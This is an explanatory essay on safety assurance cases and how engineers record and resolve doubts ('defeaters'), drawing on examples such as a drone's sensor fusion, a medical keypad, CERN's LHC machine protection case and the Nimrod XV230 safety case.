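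The list of doubts also needs a justification, since a short list might only mean that nobody looked hard. The worked example gives a sample justification, which is that suitably qualified and experienced people identified the doubts in a review. A real project would hold its own review, use the categories from the workshop as prompts, and add any new doubts it found.

The aim of the second stage is to turn every defeater into an ordinary claim supported by evidence. The example does this for three doubts, about traceability, test cases and the allocation of requirements.

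Engineers normally trace a requirement back to the need it serves, and forward to the part of the design that implements it and the tests that check it. For a trained neural network, they can trace a requirement forward to training data, learning settings and test cases, but usually not to the lines of code or the parts of the network that implement it. They can therefore show that the network handles particular examples, but not that it handles every situation the requirement covers.

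The proposed solution is for developers to link many more tests and simulations to the requirement and to retest after each change to see what it affected. They may also rewrite the requirement to state more clearly which cases the system can and can't detect. A narrower requirement may make the vehicle less useful or restrict where it can operate, but developers are more likely to be able to show that the vehicle meets it.

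The doubt about test cases arises when requirements are too broad or ambiguous. One of the templates' examples of informal wording is "always yield to traffic on the left". To write a test for it, a tester would have to decide whether a stationary van with its engine running counts as traffic, and how close a bicycle has to be before the vehicle must yield. A tester who can't say what the right result would be has found a fault in the requirement. The developers can then reword it, write more tests and have someone review them. They can also test at several levels, from single modules through simulation to field trials.

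The doubt about allocation is that developers may be unable to divide a requirement cleanly between components, or that the machine-learning component may not meet its share of the requirement. Developers can add a monitor that guards against the worst behaviour, or change the requirement to something achievable.

Rewording the requirement to make it specific can remove the doubt about test cases, because testers can then derive tests from it. The doubt about traceability still holds, because nobody has traced the requirement into the network. The developers have only made the missing trace matter less. The team acknowledges that people writing a case may reduce a defeater's impact without removing it, or may change what the case claims. It compares this with the existing practice of listing the requirements a system does not meet and explaining why this does not reduce safety. Developers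 must tell the person responsible for the risk about any new limits on the system, and pass them on to users, for example through training. In the later vocabulary of Assurance 2.0, what remains of the traceability doubt would have to be explicitly accepted as a residual risk.

These resolutions are proposals. The team had not yet applied the templates to a particular vehicle, and planned to do so next.

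Turning a doubt into an ordinary claim can also hide where the claim came from. A claim that extra tests cover a requirement looks like any other claim about testing. Unless its narrative mentions the missing trace, someone may later mistake the extra tests for duplicates and cut them to save money.

Recording more can also make a case too complex. If the reviewers were poorly qualified, their list of doubts may be unreliable. The case could include an argument about the reviewers' competence, then another about the evidence for that competence, and so on. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against "unnecessary and disproportionate complexity" here, and remark elsewhere that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", but they give no rule for when to stop. They leave further claims about confidence out of their diagram to keep it readable, and suggest that the supporting narrative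 is probably a better place for them.

### What the record should contain

In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, computer scientists at Iowa State University, move the detail out of the diagram and onto a standard form. They note that some engineers have added this sort of detail to the argument itself, but that the argument soon becomes unwieldy. The form is based on the "model card", a short standard description that developers publish with an AI model.

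To decide what the form should contain, the research team searched four research databases, followed up references, and added work from AI auditing and software design, which gave them 46 papers. Two researchers independently labelled the documentation problems and good practices in these papers, then settled their differences. The whole team combined the results with its own experience of building safety cases to produce 16 criteria in five themes.

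| Theme | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Provenance | How someone found the doubt; what prompted it; the version and stage of the system at the time |
| Auditability | The expertise of the people or tools involved; a trail of their contributions and challenges |
| Justification and scope | Reasons for raising, ranking or dismissing the doubt; the assumptions behind it; its severity and likelihood; the operating conditions in which it applies; the component it affects |
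| Mitigation | The remedy and its limits; plans for monitoring and triggers for another look; the remaining risk; the reliability of the remedy and its evidence |
| Dialectic reasoning | Objections and replies; the status and the decisions at each round of review |

The card arranges these under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. A header gives the identifier, type, version, date and status. The type comes from an existing classification, such as the one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025).

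### A card for a drone

One of the two published examples concerns a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's line of sight and so must detect other aircraft by itself. Its detect-and-avoid subsystem combines radar, a camera and the position reports that other aircraft broadcast by radio. The safety case includes the argument that this combination makes detection more reliable because the sensors provide redundancy. The card below, shortened and reworded, records a challenge to that argument.

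| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | BVLOS-DF-01; sensor fusion confidence; evidence validity; version 1.0; March 2025; open |
| **What** | |
| Claim affected | The subsystem reliably identifies and classifies all nearby airborne hazards |
| Doubt | When the sensors disagree, the subsystem's confidence drops and it switches back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", so it misses obstacles or reports false ones |
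| Source | Analysis of simulated trials, confirmed by data from real flights in the Arizona desert in 2024 |
| **Why** | |
| Rationale | If individual sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies errors they share |
| Assumption | Sensor noise follows the same pattern in every environment |
| Severity | Moderate to high: late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights |
| **Who** | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation; no automated tools |
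| **When** | In mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon or partial cloud; in 15% of 100 test missions; during operational testing |
| **Where** | The part of the subsystem that combines the sensors and estimates confidence; daytime flights |
| **How** | |
| Remedy | Limit the camera mount so that the camera does not point too close to the sun |
| Reliability | Results stayed within 95% confidence bands over 50 repeated flights; strong agreement with manual labels |
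| Limits | Not available on all airframes |
| Remaining risk | The drone may still miss an aircraft, and several sensors may degrade together; cautious alerts and an emergency descent or landing are the fallback |

The rationale on the card explains why redundancy, such as another sensor, may not help. It also states that the subsystem's own confidence score becomes a poor guide to how well it is detecting things. A diagram might have recorded only that the sensors can disagree.

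A reviewer could also question several details on the card. The description of the doubt mentions radar clutter and partly hidden objects, and the trigger includes cloud, but keeping the camera away from the sun deals only with glare. The delay before the manoeuvres is listed as more than 1.5 seconds and counted as a breach of a two-second limit, which does not follow unless other delays are added to it. The number of flights is eight, 100 or 50, depending on the field, and nothing on the card shows how these sets of flights are related. The claim's identifier also differs from the one in the paper's text, a small slip that makes the doubt harder to trace. With these points unresolved, "Open" is the right status for the doubt.

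The other example is a doubt with the status "mitigated", about a molecular program in which strands of DNA react with each other to carry out a computation. Such programs might one day control drug delivery inside the body. This one is supposed to register the order in which its inputs arrive. The doubt is that reaction speeds and concentrations vary more than assumed in the argument, so the outputs come at the wrong times. In the laboratory, the problem appeared when the delay between inputs exceeded 20 minutes, and it appeared consistently in three runs with longer "toeholds", the short stretches of DNA where an incoming strand first attaches.

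The researchers adjusted the toehold lengths and fixed the range of input concentrations. When they repeated the tests with delays of 10 to 30 minutes, the output came within 5% of the predicted time. According to the card, the remedy doesn't cover long-term storage or changes in the salt content of the solution, and temperature still affects the reactions, so "mitigated" applies only to controlled conditions. The remedy allows toeholds of five to seven units, which includes the lengths of six and seven at which the problem occurred. Controlling the concentrations may therefore account for most of the improvement, though this isn't established in the card.

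### How far the evidence for the cards goes

The two examples show that people can fill in the form for very different systems, but not that it improves safety cases or that reviewers who use it catch more mistakes. Gohar and colleagues ran no user studies and leave wider testing to future work. They developed the form partly by applying it to the two example systems, so these can't serve as an independent test. They have released twelve more cards from seven systems, which other researchers can examine.

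In their experience, filling in a card made people think harder. Several defeaters they had seen in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", whereas the card prompts its user to explain how the failure would happen and how much it would matter. They also found that reviewers could understand the cards, but they report this as a lesson from practice, without measurements.

A complete card takes time to write, and a large case may need hundreds. Gohar and colleagues recommend starting with systems that keep changing and are maintained by a different team from the one that built them, because the maintainers can't easily ask the builders about their reasoning.

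A form also cannot ensure that people fill it in honestly. The researchers warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out or misclassify serious doubts and carefully document minor ones, so that a case looks stronger than it is. Omitted doubts are hard to spot because a missing card is less obvious than a blank field. The researchers suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of failure records and outside assessment as possible checks.

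### Why a dismissed doubt needs its reasons

A refuted defeater no longer affects the case, so deleting it might seem simplest. Another option is to write "not applicable" beside it, as the 2021 templates allow. In those templates, a doubt can also lead to new claims elsewhere in the case or new evidence beneath the doubt itself.

Suppose a reviewer worries that a delivery vehicle on a military base may fail to stop for someone who steps out between parked lorries. The developers dismiss the doubt because people on the base always use the marked crossings. If they record that reason rather than just "not applicable", another reviewer can check it, for example by watching where people cross. Gohar and colleagues consider an explicit rationale especially important for dismissed doubts, because reviewers need to audit the decision to dismiss them.

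Recording the reason also saves work. Two years later, a new engineer will probably have the same worry about the parked lorries. With a record, the engineer can check whether the earlier answer still holds, rather than investigating from the beginning or assuming that someone must have dealt with the worry. Gohar and colleagues, drawing on the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), warn that much of the insight from earlier reviews is lost if nobody keeps the objections and replies.

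Then the base holds an open day. Visitors don't know about the crossings, so the reason for dismissing the doubt no longer applies. A team that has recorded the assumption can find all the decisions that depended on it and reopen them. The 2021 templates mention this assumption, that pedestrians always use crossings, as one that may prove wrong and that developers should record and review. The criteria for the cards also include the events that should trigger a new review. For this doubt, a short entry such as "reopen if the public is admitted" would be enough.

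### When the argument under attack has gone

Doubts that turned out to be right are harder to document. Suppose the drone's developers limit the camera mount as suggested on the card, and that this solves the whole problem. They narrow the argument's claim to reliable detection while the camera points well away from the sun, and add a claim that the mount keeps it pointed that way. A newcomer now finds the old doubt, that glare confuses the sensors, beside an argument that already excludes glare, and can't tell whether the doubt is outstanding, mistaken or out of date.

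Marking the defeater as addressed is the quicker of the two remedies that Bloomfield and colleagues offer. For the drone, the comment might read: "Version 1 relied on all three sensors in glare. Test flights showed late manoeuvres. Version 2 limits the camera mount." This preserves the history, and a version number on the card helps readers find the old argument if someone has kept it.

The other remedy is to rewrite the investigation as a refutation. The doubt "Glare confuses the sensors" then has a new argument beneath it that the mount keeps the camera away from the sun, and that test flights confirm detection is reliable when it does. A reader can check this argument against the current case.

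The rewritten version also shows where the problem is if a repair is later undone, as long as the team keeps the evidence up to date. Suppose a software update removes the limit on the camera mount. A refuted defeater depends on its evidence, so when the team withdraws the evidence about the mount, the refutation fails, the doubt becomes active again, and the claim about detection loses its support. A comment would go on describing the old repair without affecting the claim, because the status rules ignore comments.

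Rewriting the record makes a real flaw look like a false alarm. Someone who investigates an accident, or designs the next drone, would want to know that the first version manoeuvred too late. Rewriting also takes more effort than adding a note. However, Bloomfield and colleagues want every exploratory defeater in a finished case to have been refuted or, in exceptional cases, accepted as a residual risk, which favours rewriting. A team that rewrites can still state in the refutation that the doubt was once correct and which version it applied to. This takes little effort and preserves most of what the note would have recorded.

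### Crosses and dashed arrows

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) gained its own way to record doubts in May 2021, when the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) issued the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)*. In GSN, claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". Under the new Dialectic Extension, authors draw a dashed arrow from a goal or solution to the part of the argument it challenges, which can be any element or a link between two elements. They can also challenge a challenge, and they cross out the target of any challenge that succeeds.

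SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) says the purpose is to record counter-arguments and counter-evidence, and how the authors have addressed them. It connects this to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

The notation is flexible, but the standard does not prescribe what happens to a challenge afterwards. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it treats keeping defeaters and presenting them in the final argument as "choices to be made by the practitioner". Authors who find a defeated element are also usually expected to restructure the argument. This may remove the crossed-out goal, leaving the dashed arrow with nothing to point to. The new symbols include a mark for a defeated element but none for a flaw that has since been repaired.

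Leaving the choice to the practitioner makes sense for a notation that people use on projects of every size. A team of three may need only a list of old challenges in a spreadsheet. But an assessor who opens a GSN case with no challenges in it can't tell whether nobody raised any or someone removed them. Teams could avoid this by stating their retention policy in the case. A defeater card would also work, since Gohar and colleagues designed it to be independent of any particular notation.

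### What assessors should see

Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement over whether evaluators should consider defeaters at all when deciding whether to approve a system. They quote their colleague Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". A brief is the document in which a lawyer sets out one side's case. On this view, developers should debate while they build the argument, then give the assessor the finished result.

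There are practical reasons to agree. Hundreds of settled doubts can make the main argument hard to follow, and the assessor's job is to judge whether that argument is good, not how hard it was to write. Some people also want evaluators to review the finished argument independently of its developers. An assessor who starts with the developers' doubts may check only the answers to those and never think of a different one. Defeater hacking would also exploit the fact that a long list of refuted objections looks impressive even if most of them were easy to refute.

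However, evaluators may want to know whether the developers seriously considered that they might be wrong. They will also have their own doubts and want to see whether someone has already raised them and what the answer was. Bloomfield and colleagues think refuted defeaters can greatly help evaluators understand a case. Even the comparison with a brief partly supports this, because a competent lawyer deals with the other side's best points before the judge raises them. An assessor who suspects that the developers chose easy doubts also needs to see those doubts to check.

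The Clarissa tools let users hide or reveal defeaters and the investigations beneath them, so the same case can serve readers who want to see settled doubts and readers who don't. An assessor could also use both views in turn. They could first read the argument with the defeaters hidden and write down every doubt that comes to mind, which would protect their independence. They could then reveal the developers' doubts and see which of their own the developers had missed. The comparison would give a rough measure of how thoroughly the developers had searched. This would take longer than a single reading, and nobody has yet tested whether it finds more faults.

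## A medical device and CERN's particle accelerator: arguing only by eliminating doubts

In eliminative argumentation, engineers begin with the reasons why a claim might be false or badly supported, and they gain confidence in it only by eliminating those reasons. In the cases described so far, by contrast, engineers first argue that a system is safe and then attach doubts to that argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

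Part of the appeal is psychological. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes asking its engineers to argue that their system is unsafe, in the hope that confirmation bias will then help them find faults.

The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed a method for discovering laws of nature. He distrusted conclusions based only on a list of favourable instances. He thought someone studying heat, for example, should also collect cases that closely resemble hot things but have no heat, and reject any explanation that doesn't fit them. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea from Bacon to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who turned it into a system for grading hypotheses. One of Cohen's examples is von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned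 to food on a blue card, but they might have been following its smell or recognising its shape. Repeating the same trial many times would not have ruled out either explanation, so von Frisch also varied the smell and shape.

Evidence in an eliminative argument therefore counts only to the extent that it removes doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, give the example of a doubt that 15,000 successful test runs would eliminate. Another 15,000 successes would add nothing to the argument for the same claim. They could support a claim of a lower failure rate, but that is a stronger claim with doubts of its own.

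### Doubts about a keypad

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) uses the example of a medical device whose users type in its settings. The example starts with the claim that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three doubts concern the claim itself: a user may press two keys at once, different users may read the markings differently, and a single press may register twice, which is known as bounce. Another doubt concerns the inference. The designers may have dealt with every error they identified but missed one, such as people entering ten times the intended dose because the decimal point is too close to the zero.

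The paper develops only the doubt about the markings. The claim is now that the markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and usage logs that record no user errors. Both kinds of evidence raise further doubts.

| Doubt | What it attacks | What eliminates it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can find an ambiguous marking | The claim (rebutting) | The design review | Eliminated |
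| The experts reviewed an old design | The review as evidence (undermining) | Records showing which version they reviewed | Eliminated |
| The review process was poor | The inference from the review (undercutting) | The reviewers followed accepted practice | Eliminated |
| Users have made errors because of the markings | The claim (rebutting) | The logs, once the four doubts below are settled | Open |
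| The logs are inaccurate | The logs as evidence (undermining) | A check of the logs | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | The inference from the logs (undercutting) | Enough trials, in enough situations | Eliminated |
| The users were not typical | The inference from the logs (undercutting) | Trials with typical users | Open |
| The conditions were not typical | The inference from the logs (undercutting) | Trials in typical conditions | Open |

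The paper marks the doubts about the design version, the accuracy of the logs and the number of trials as eliminated, but describes no evidence. The table's entries for these three doubts, and for the two at the bottom, are examples of evidence that would eliminate them. The open doubts are serious because, if rested technicians tried the keypad in a bright room, even flawless logs would be weak evidence of how a tired nurse would use it at night.

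If an investigation confirms a doubt, the 2012 report offers a choice between fixing the system and narrowing the claim until the problem falls outside it. The report has no equivalent of the residual risk in Assurance 2.0.

Somebody could then ask how anyone knows that the reviewers followed accepted practice. Goodenough and colleagues agree that such questions have no natural end, and remark that newcomers to the method find this disturbing. They stop when a claim seems so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. They argue that every safety case stops somewhere, and that their diagrams at least show reviewers where it stops.

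### Scoring confidence as i|n

The three researchers also propose a score for confidence in a claim. If engineers have identified n reasons to doubt the claim and eliminated i of them, their confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". Only the most specific doubts count. In the keypad example, six more specific doubts replace the two that attack the claim directly, and four of the six are eliminated, so the score is 4|6. The score for the inference from the logs alone is 1|3.

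A score of 2|4 means that two of four doubts have been eliminated. It is not a fraction or an ordinary probability, so it differs from 1|2, which leaves one doubt open instead of two. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts yet, but the claim may well be true.

The 2012 report illustrates the difference with a program made up of four blocks of code. The concern is errors so gross that any run of the faulty block would expose them. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully, raising the score from 0|4 to 3|4. If each block had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such an error, the test would raise the probability that the program has none only from 0.996 to 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues think the score better shows what the test achieved.

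They then consider whether the test itself can be trusted, and leave three doubts open: the oracle may be wrong, the testers may have used the wrong version, and the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. They also raise a fourth doubt, whether successful runs imply that there are no gross errors, and eliminate it with a proof. The score is now 4|8, although nothing about the program or the test has changed.

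The score can thus move for several reasons. Suppose a team starts at 3|4.

| What happens next | Score | Doubts still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 out of 4 | 1 |
| The team finds two new doubts | 3 out of 6 | 3 |
| The team finds two new doubts and eliminates both | 5 out of 6 | 1 |
| Somebody splits the open doubt into three | 3 out of 6 | 3 |
| Somebody splits an eliminated doubt into three | 5 out of 6 | 1 |

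When the team finds two new doubts, the score looks worse, but the weaknesses were already there and the team now knows more. Splitting the open doubt, as a programmer might do by dividing the untested block into three smaller ones, produces the same score without anybody learning anything. Dividing a block that has already passed takes the score to 5|6 with no further testing.

### Objections to counting

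Goodenough and colleagues give an example of this problem. The four-block program has only two possible routes, and the test followed one of them. The score is 1|2 if routes are counted and 3|4 if blocks are counted, with one doubt left open in both cases. They warn against comparing scores from differently built arguments, and advise looking at the doubts still open, because those show what work is left.

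This advice also works when somebody splits an eliminated doubt, since the number of open doubts stays at one, but it fails when somebody splits an open doubt, because one open doubt becomes three. Reading the open doubts instead of counting them avoids this problem.

Graydon, a researcher at NASA, objects that counting eliminated doubts treats all doubts as equally important. He imagines two doubts about a set of software test results. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, and stray memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Nobody can rule out the memory errors, but they are far less worrying. Even so, eliminating either doubt gives the same score of 1|2.

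Cohen's original system avoided this by putting the tests in order. Each test repeated the variations in all the earlier ones and added another, so a hypothesis that passed three tests had survived all the variations that one with two passes had, and more. His number was a rank, like a place in a race, which shows who finished ahead but not by how much. It also applied only to hypotheses of the same kind. The doubts in a safety case have no such order, so a team that has eliminated three trivial doubts can score higher than one that has eliminated two grave ones.

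Goodenough and his co-authors accept that doubts differ in importance. In a reply Graydon quotes, they say developers would leave out trivial doubts, just as they wouldn't pad a safety case with negligible hazards to make it look thorough. Graydon answers that two honest analysts may still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. The remaining doubts would also still differ in importance. If the experts reviewed the wrong keypad, their review may be worthless, whereas logs from slightly unusual users are only weaker evidence.

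Graydon recommends renaming the score and telling readers that nobody has shown it to be valid. He has a stake in the question, since he co-wrote a 2011 proposal for listing doubts and arguing about them without a score. But he objects to the arithmetic, and engineers can drop the score and keep the method. The published accounts of the largest public example, from CERN, describe each doubt and what became of it, and give no score.

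### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider to send two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) compare a single beam to an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. A beam that strays can badly damage the machine. The machine protection system therefore monitors for lost particles and diverts both beams into a large block of graphite if it detects too many. It has 400 microseconds to do this. Detecting and reporting the loss takes up to 80 microseconds, passing on the request to remove the beams takes up to 120, and removing them takes up to 178, which leaves 22 in the worst case.

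A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, wrote an eliminative case for this system. The work took about three months and 92 working days. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) describes the result, and the case itself is public. At that point the case had 509 nodes, or boxes in the diagram, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. Claims outnumber defeaters because the team usually needed claims and evidence to eliminate a doubt, so even an eliminative case contains a good deal of ordinary positive argument.

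One claim is that a request to remove the beams will get through in less than 100 microseconds. Damage to the transmission lines might block the request, which is a reason to doubt the claim. The design eliminates this doubt because a continuous signal on the lines means "carry on". If the lines break, the signal stops and the system removes the beams.

To resolve other doubts, the engineers had to look at a different part of the system. For example, the claim that the absorbers can take the energy of a stray beam holds for a beam of normal density, but the equipment that removes beams doesn't control their density. To eliminate this doubt, the team had to refer to the argument another engineer was writing about the monitors. The finished case had six such links between its main branches, all beneath defeaters. Viger and colleagues therefore say the doubts helped reveal how the subsystems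 depend on each other.

### What the review at CERN changed

The team worked from public documents and sorted the 105 doubts by how well those documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the list and edited the argument, and 27 doubts were reclassified as a result.

| How well the public documents dealt with the doubt | Before CERN's review | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residual: risk not mitigated | 9 | 7 |
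| Not explored | 6 | 3 |
| Addressed, but not in detail | 24 | 14 |
| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Not relevant to the system | 3 | 1 |

The main finding is the seven residual doubts and the three unexplored ones. Millet and colleagues describe ten defeaters as exposing unmitigated risks in the protection system, and report that CERN's experts confirmed them. The 2025 paper reports only that the experts agreed ten doubts were relevant, and that the public documents did not deal with them in detail. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, because the system may protect against risks that the public documents do not cover in detail.

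In the 2023 paper, a "residual" doubt is unresolved but considered acceptable, while an "undeveloped" doubt has no available resolution. According to the 2025 paper, however, the team left some doubts residual because it could not find evidence in the public documents, which does not make them residual risks in the Assurance 2.0 sense.

The experts' 20 comments led to modest changes in the argument. The team corrected some claims, added two items of evidence, turned three claims into defeaters and added another defeater about the monitors processing the beam's energy incorrectly. It also marked as undeveloped a doubt about a sudden loss of power to the equipment that removes the beams. Neither paper mentions any change to the collider. The team used the case to suggest performance measures that CERN might monitor, but CERN replied that it already tracked them.

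This may be all one can expect from a case written years after the system went into service. The doubts came too late to influence the design, and Viger and colleagues note that developers normally write a case while building the system. The exercise does show that a small team of outsiders could, with little effort, reconstruct most of the reasoning behind a very complex machine and identify where the public record was thin.

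Evidence from projects in progress is harder to examine. In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs published their experience of using the method on seven industrial systems. They reported that it increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors, but their lessons are informal and the full cases are not public. Viger and colleagues give the sizes of the cases: 149, 257, 484 and 513 nodes for four automotive systems, 40 and 95 for two rail systems, and 14 for an industrial controller. Critical Systems Labs also develops Socrates, the editing software used for the CERN case, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success.

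### Does a refuted doubt add confidence?

In eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as doubts are removed, but in Assurance 2.0 refuting a doubt leaves the case only as strong as it was before the doubt was raised. When a defeater turns out to be false, Bloomfield and colleagues write, the doubt "is annulled and the original case stands". They assess confidence separately, from the strength of the evidence and of each step, regardless of how many doubts have been refuted.

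The keypad example can show how far apart these views are. Suppose there are five doubts, three of them eliminated, so the score is 3|5. Someone then asks for the first time whether the experts reviewed the current design, and the score becomes 3|6. Checking the version number eliminates this doubt, and the score becomes 4|6. Judged by the score, the team has made progress. But the number of open doubts, which Goodenough and his co-authors consider more important, has gone from two to three and back to two. By that measure the case has only been restored, as in Assurance 2.0.

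Whether the team should now be more confident depends on what it believed at the start. If its members had assumed that the experts had the right design, the question lowered their confidence and the answer restored it. If they had allowed that something might be wrong with the review, they have now ruled out one possible problem and can reasonably be a little more confident than before. The gain is larger if the doubt was serious and the check could easily have confirmed it. Refuting a far-fetched objection adds almost no confidence, even if the refutation is long.

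A history of refuted doubts is also evidence of how thoroughly the developers searched for doubts, which matters for indefeasible confidence. Fifty well-chosen objections, all investigated and refuted, give some reason to think the search was thorough. They don't strengthen the evidence about the keypad's markings, but they make it less likely that a reviewer will raise an objection nobody has considered.

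The two methods are compatible in practice, because engineers who prefer to argue by elimination can do so within an Assurance 2.0 case by using an exact defeater. The version of the electric-light case that works entirely by refutation is an example.

### Two meanings of "complete"

A team that thinks of one doubt and eliminates it scores 1|1. By the 2012 report's definition, it has total confidence in its claim, just like a team that has eliminated 105 of 105 doubts. Both cases are complete in the sense that the teams have settled every recorded doubt. Software can check this by going through the list.

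A case could also be complete if its developers have found every doubt worth raising, but nobody can check this from the list of doubts alone. In the keypad example, one of the listed doubts is that the designers may not have identified every relevant error. Eliminating this doubt would raise the score by one, the same as a check of the logs, even though the whole argument depends on it.

The method's developers have described this goal in different ways. Goodenough's slides say an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt", but the 2012 report says people will never identify them all, because a system's surroundings change and people find new uses for it. The best they can do, according to the report, is find as many as is reasonable and practicable. Even a thorough search goes out of date. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues,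 2023) describes an assurance case as valid for a system at a particular point in time.

Nobody can prove that a search for doubts has found them all, but there can be evidence of how good the search was. At CERN, experts who knew the system checked the work of a team that had studied it from documents. Viger and colleagues treat this check as a test of the search. The experts agreed that all 102 doubts the team had classed as relevant were relevant, a precision of 1. They also identified six relevant doubts that the team had not classed as relevant, so the team had found 102 of 108, a recall of 0.94.

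Of the six misses, three were already in the argument as claims, and only one was entirely new. The other two were doubts that the team had found but misjudged as irrelevant. It had dismissed only three doubts in all, so most of its dismissals were wrong.

The recall figure probably overstates the share of worthwhile doubts that the team found. It is calculated as if the experts' knowledge were complete, so a doubt that neither group thought of does not count as a miss. The experts also read the team's argument before adding to it, which may have steered them towards the same topics, and they are co-authors of the 2025 paper. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for systems that are less mature or less well documented.

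Two teams that search separately would provide better evidence of how many doubts remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 doubts and the other 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team has found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all doubts, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so roughly four are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is likely to be higher.

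The rate at which new defeaters appear is another clue to whether the search is nearly finished. Millet and colleagues tracked how quickly their engineers were adding defeaters, and used this to judge when they understood the system well enough to put probing questions to CERN. If new doubts have almost stopped appearing, the search may be nearly finished, or the searchers may be tired or out of ideas. Bringing in someone with a different background would help to tell which, because if that person quickly finds several serious doubts, there was more to find.

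Experience in service is the hardest test of the search for doubts. CERN has a system that analyses data from the collider after each experiment. Whenever something goes wrong, engineers can check whether its cause was among the recorded doubts. An unlisted cause shows that the search missed something. If every cause over a long period was already on the list, that is a good reason to trust the search. However, if a system's first failure could be catastrophic, this evidence comes too late, and assessors have to rely on what they can learn about the search beforehand.

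## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case signed off with hazards still open

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Nobody had fired on the aircraft. Fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

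The Nimrod's safety case was finished about eighteen months before the fatal accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said that 40% of the risks in the safety case "were not closed off or mitigated properly, including the fatal one".

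The documents used the term "hazard" rather than "defeater". A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as fuel close to a hot pipe. An argument organised by hazard needs a claim for each hazard that somebody has dealt with it, and that claim has no support while the hazard is open.

### Who wrote the case and who accepted it

The Ministry of Defence gave the whole task of preparing the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review printed in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, advised the ministry. BAE handed over the "completed" case and the ministry accepted it during what Haddon-Cave calls a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

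The ministry did little to test the safety case's contents, according to *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an account of the review on Human Factors 101, a website about human error. The review found it unfortunate that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

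The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, says in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that BAE's baseline reports left 40% of the hazards open and over 30% "unclassified". The two groups probably overlap, since it is hard to close a hazard before deciding how serious it is.

These percentages don't show which hazards were open. A case with only one open hazard in a hundred would have been no better if that hazard was the fire. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, which makes the catastrophic ones harder to pick out.

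### The hazard that matched the fire

The fire began in the starboard No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank. The cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying hot air from the engines, ran through the bay. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had thought two sources of fuel equally likely: an overflow from a valve on another tank during refuelling, or a leak from a coupling in the fuel pipes. After hearing further evidence, Haddon-Cave concluded that the overflow was more likely.

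If he was right, it is quite possible that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve released surplus fuel, as designed. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage and got back in through joints and seals. The duct was hot because it was working normally. An engineer looking only for broken parts could have missed the danger, which came from the locations of the valve and the duct.

The safety case discussed fire in this compartment, but much of that discussion was wrong. The table follows the manual's account, except for the suggestions in the last column to look at an aircraft, which are inferred.

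| In the safety case | On the aircraft | How somebody could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | The compartment had neither | Look inside the compartment |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning | Ask the aircrew |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition | Inspect several aircraft |
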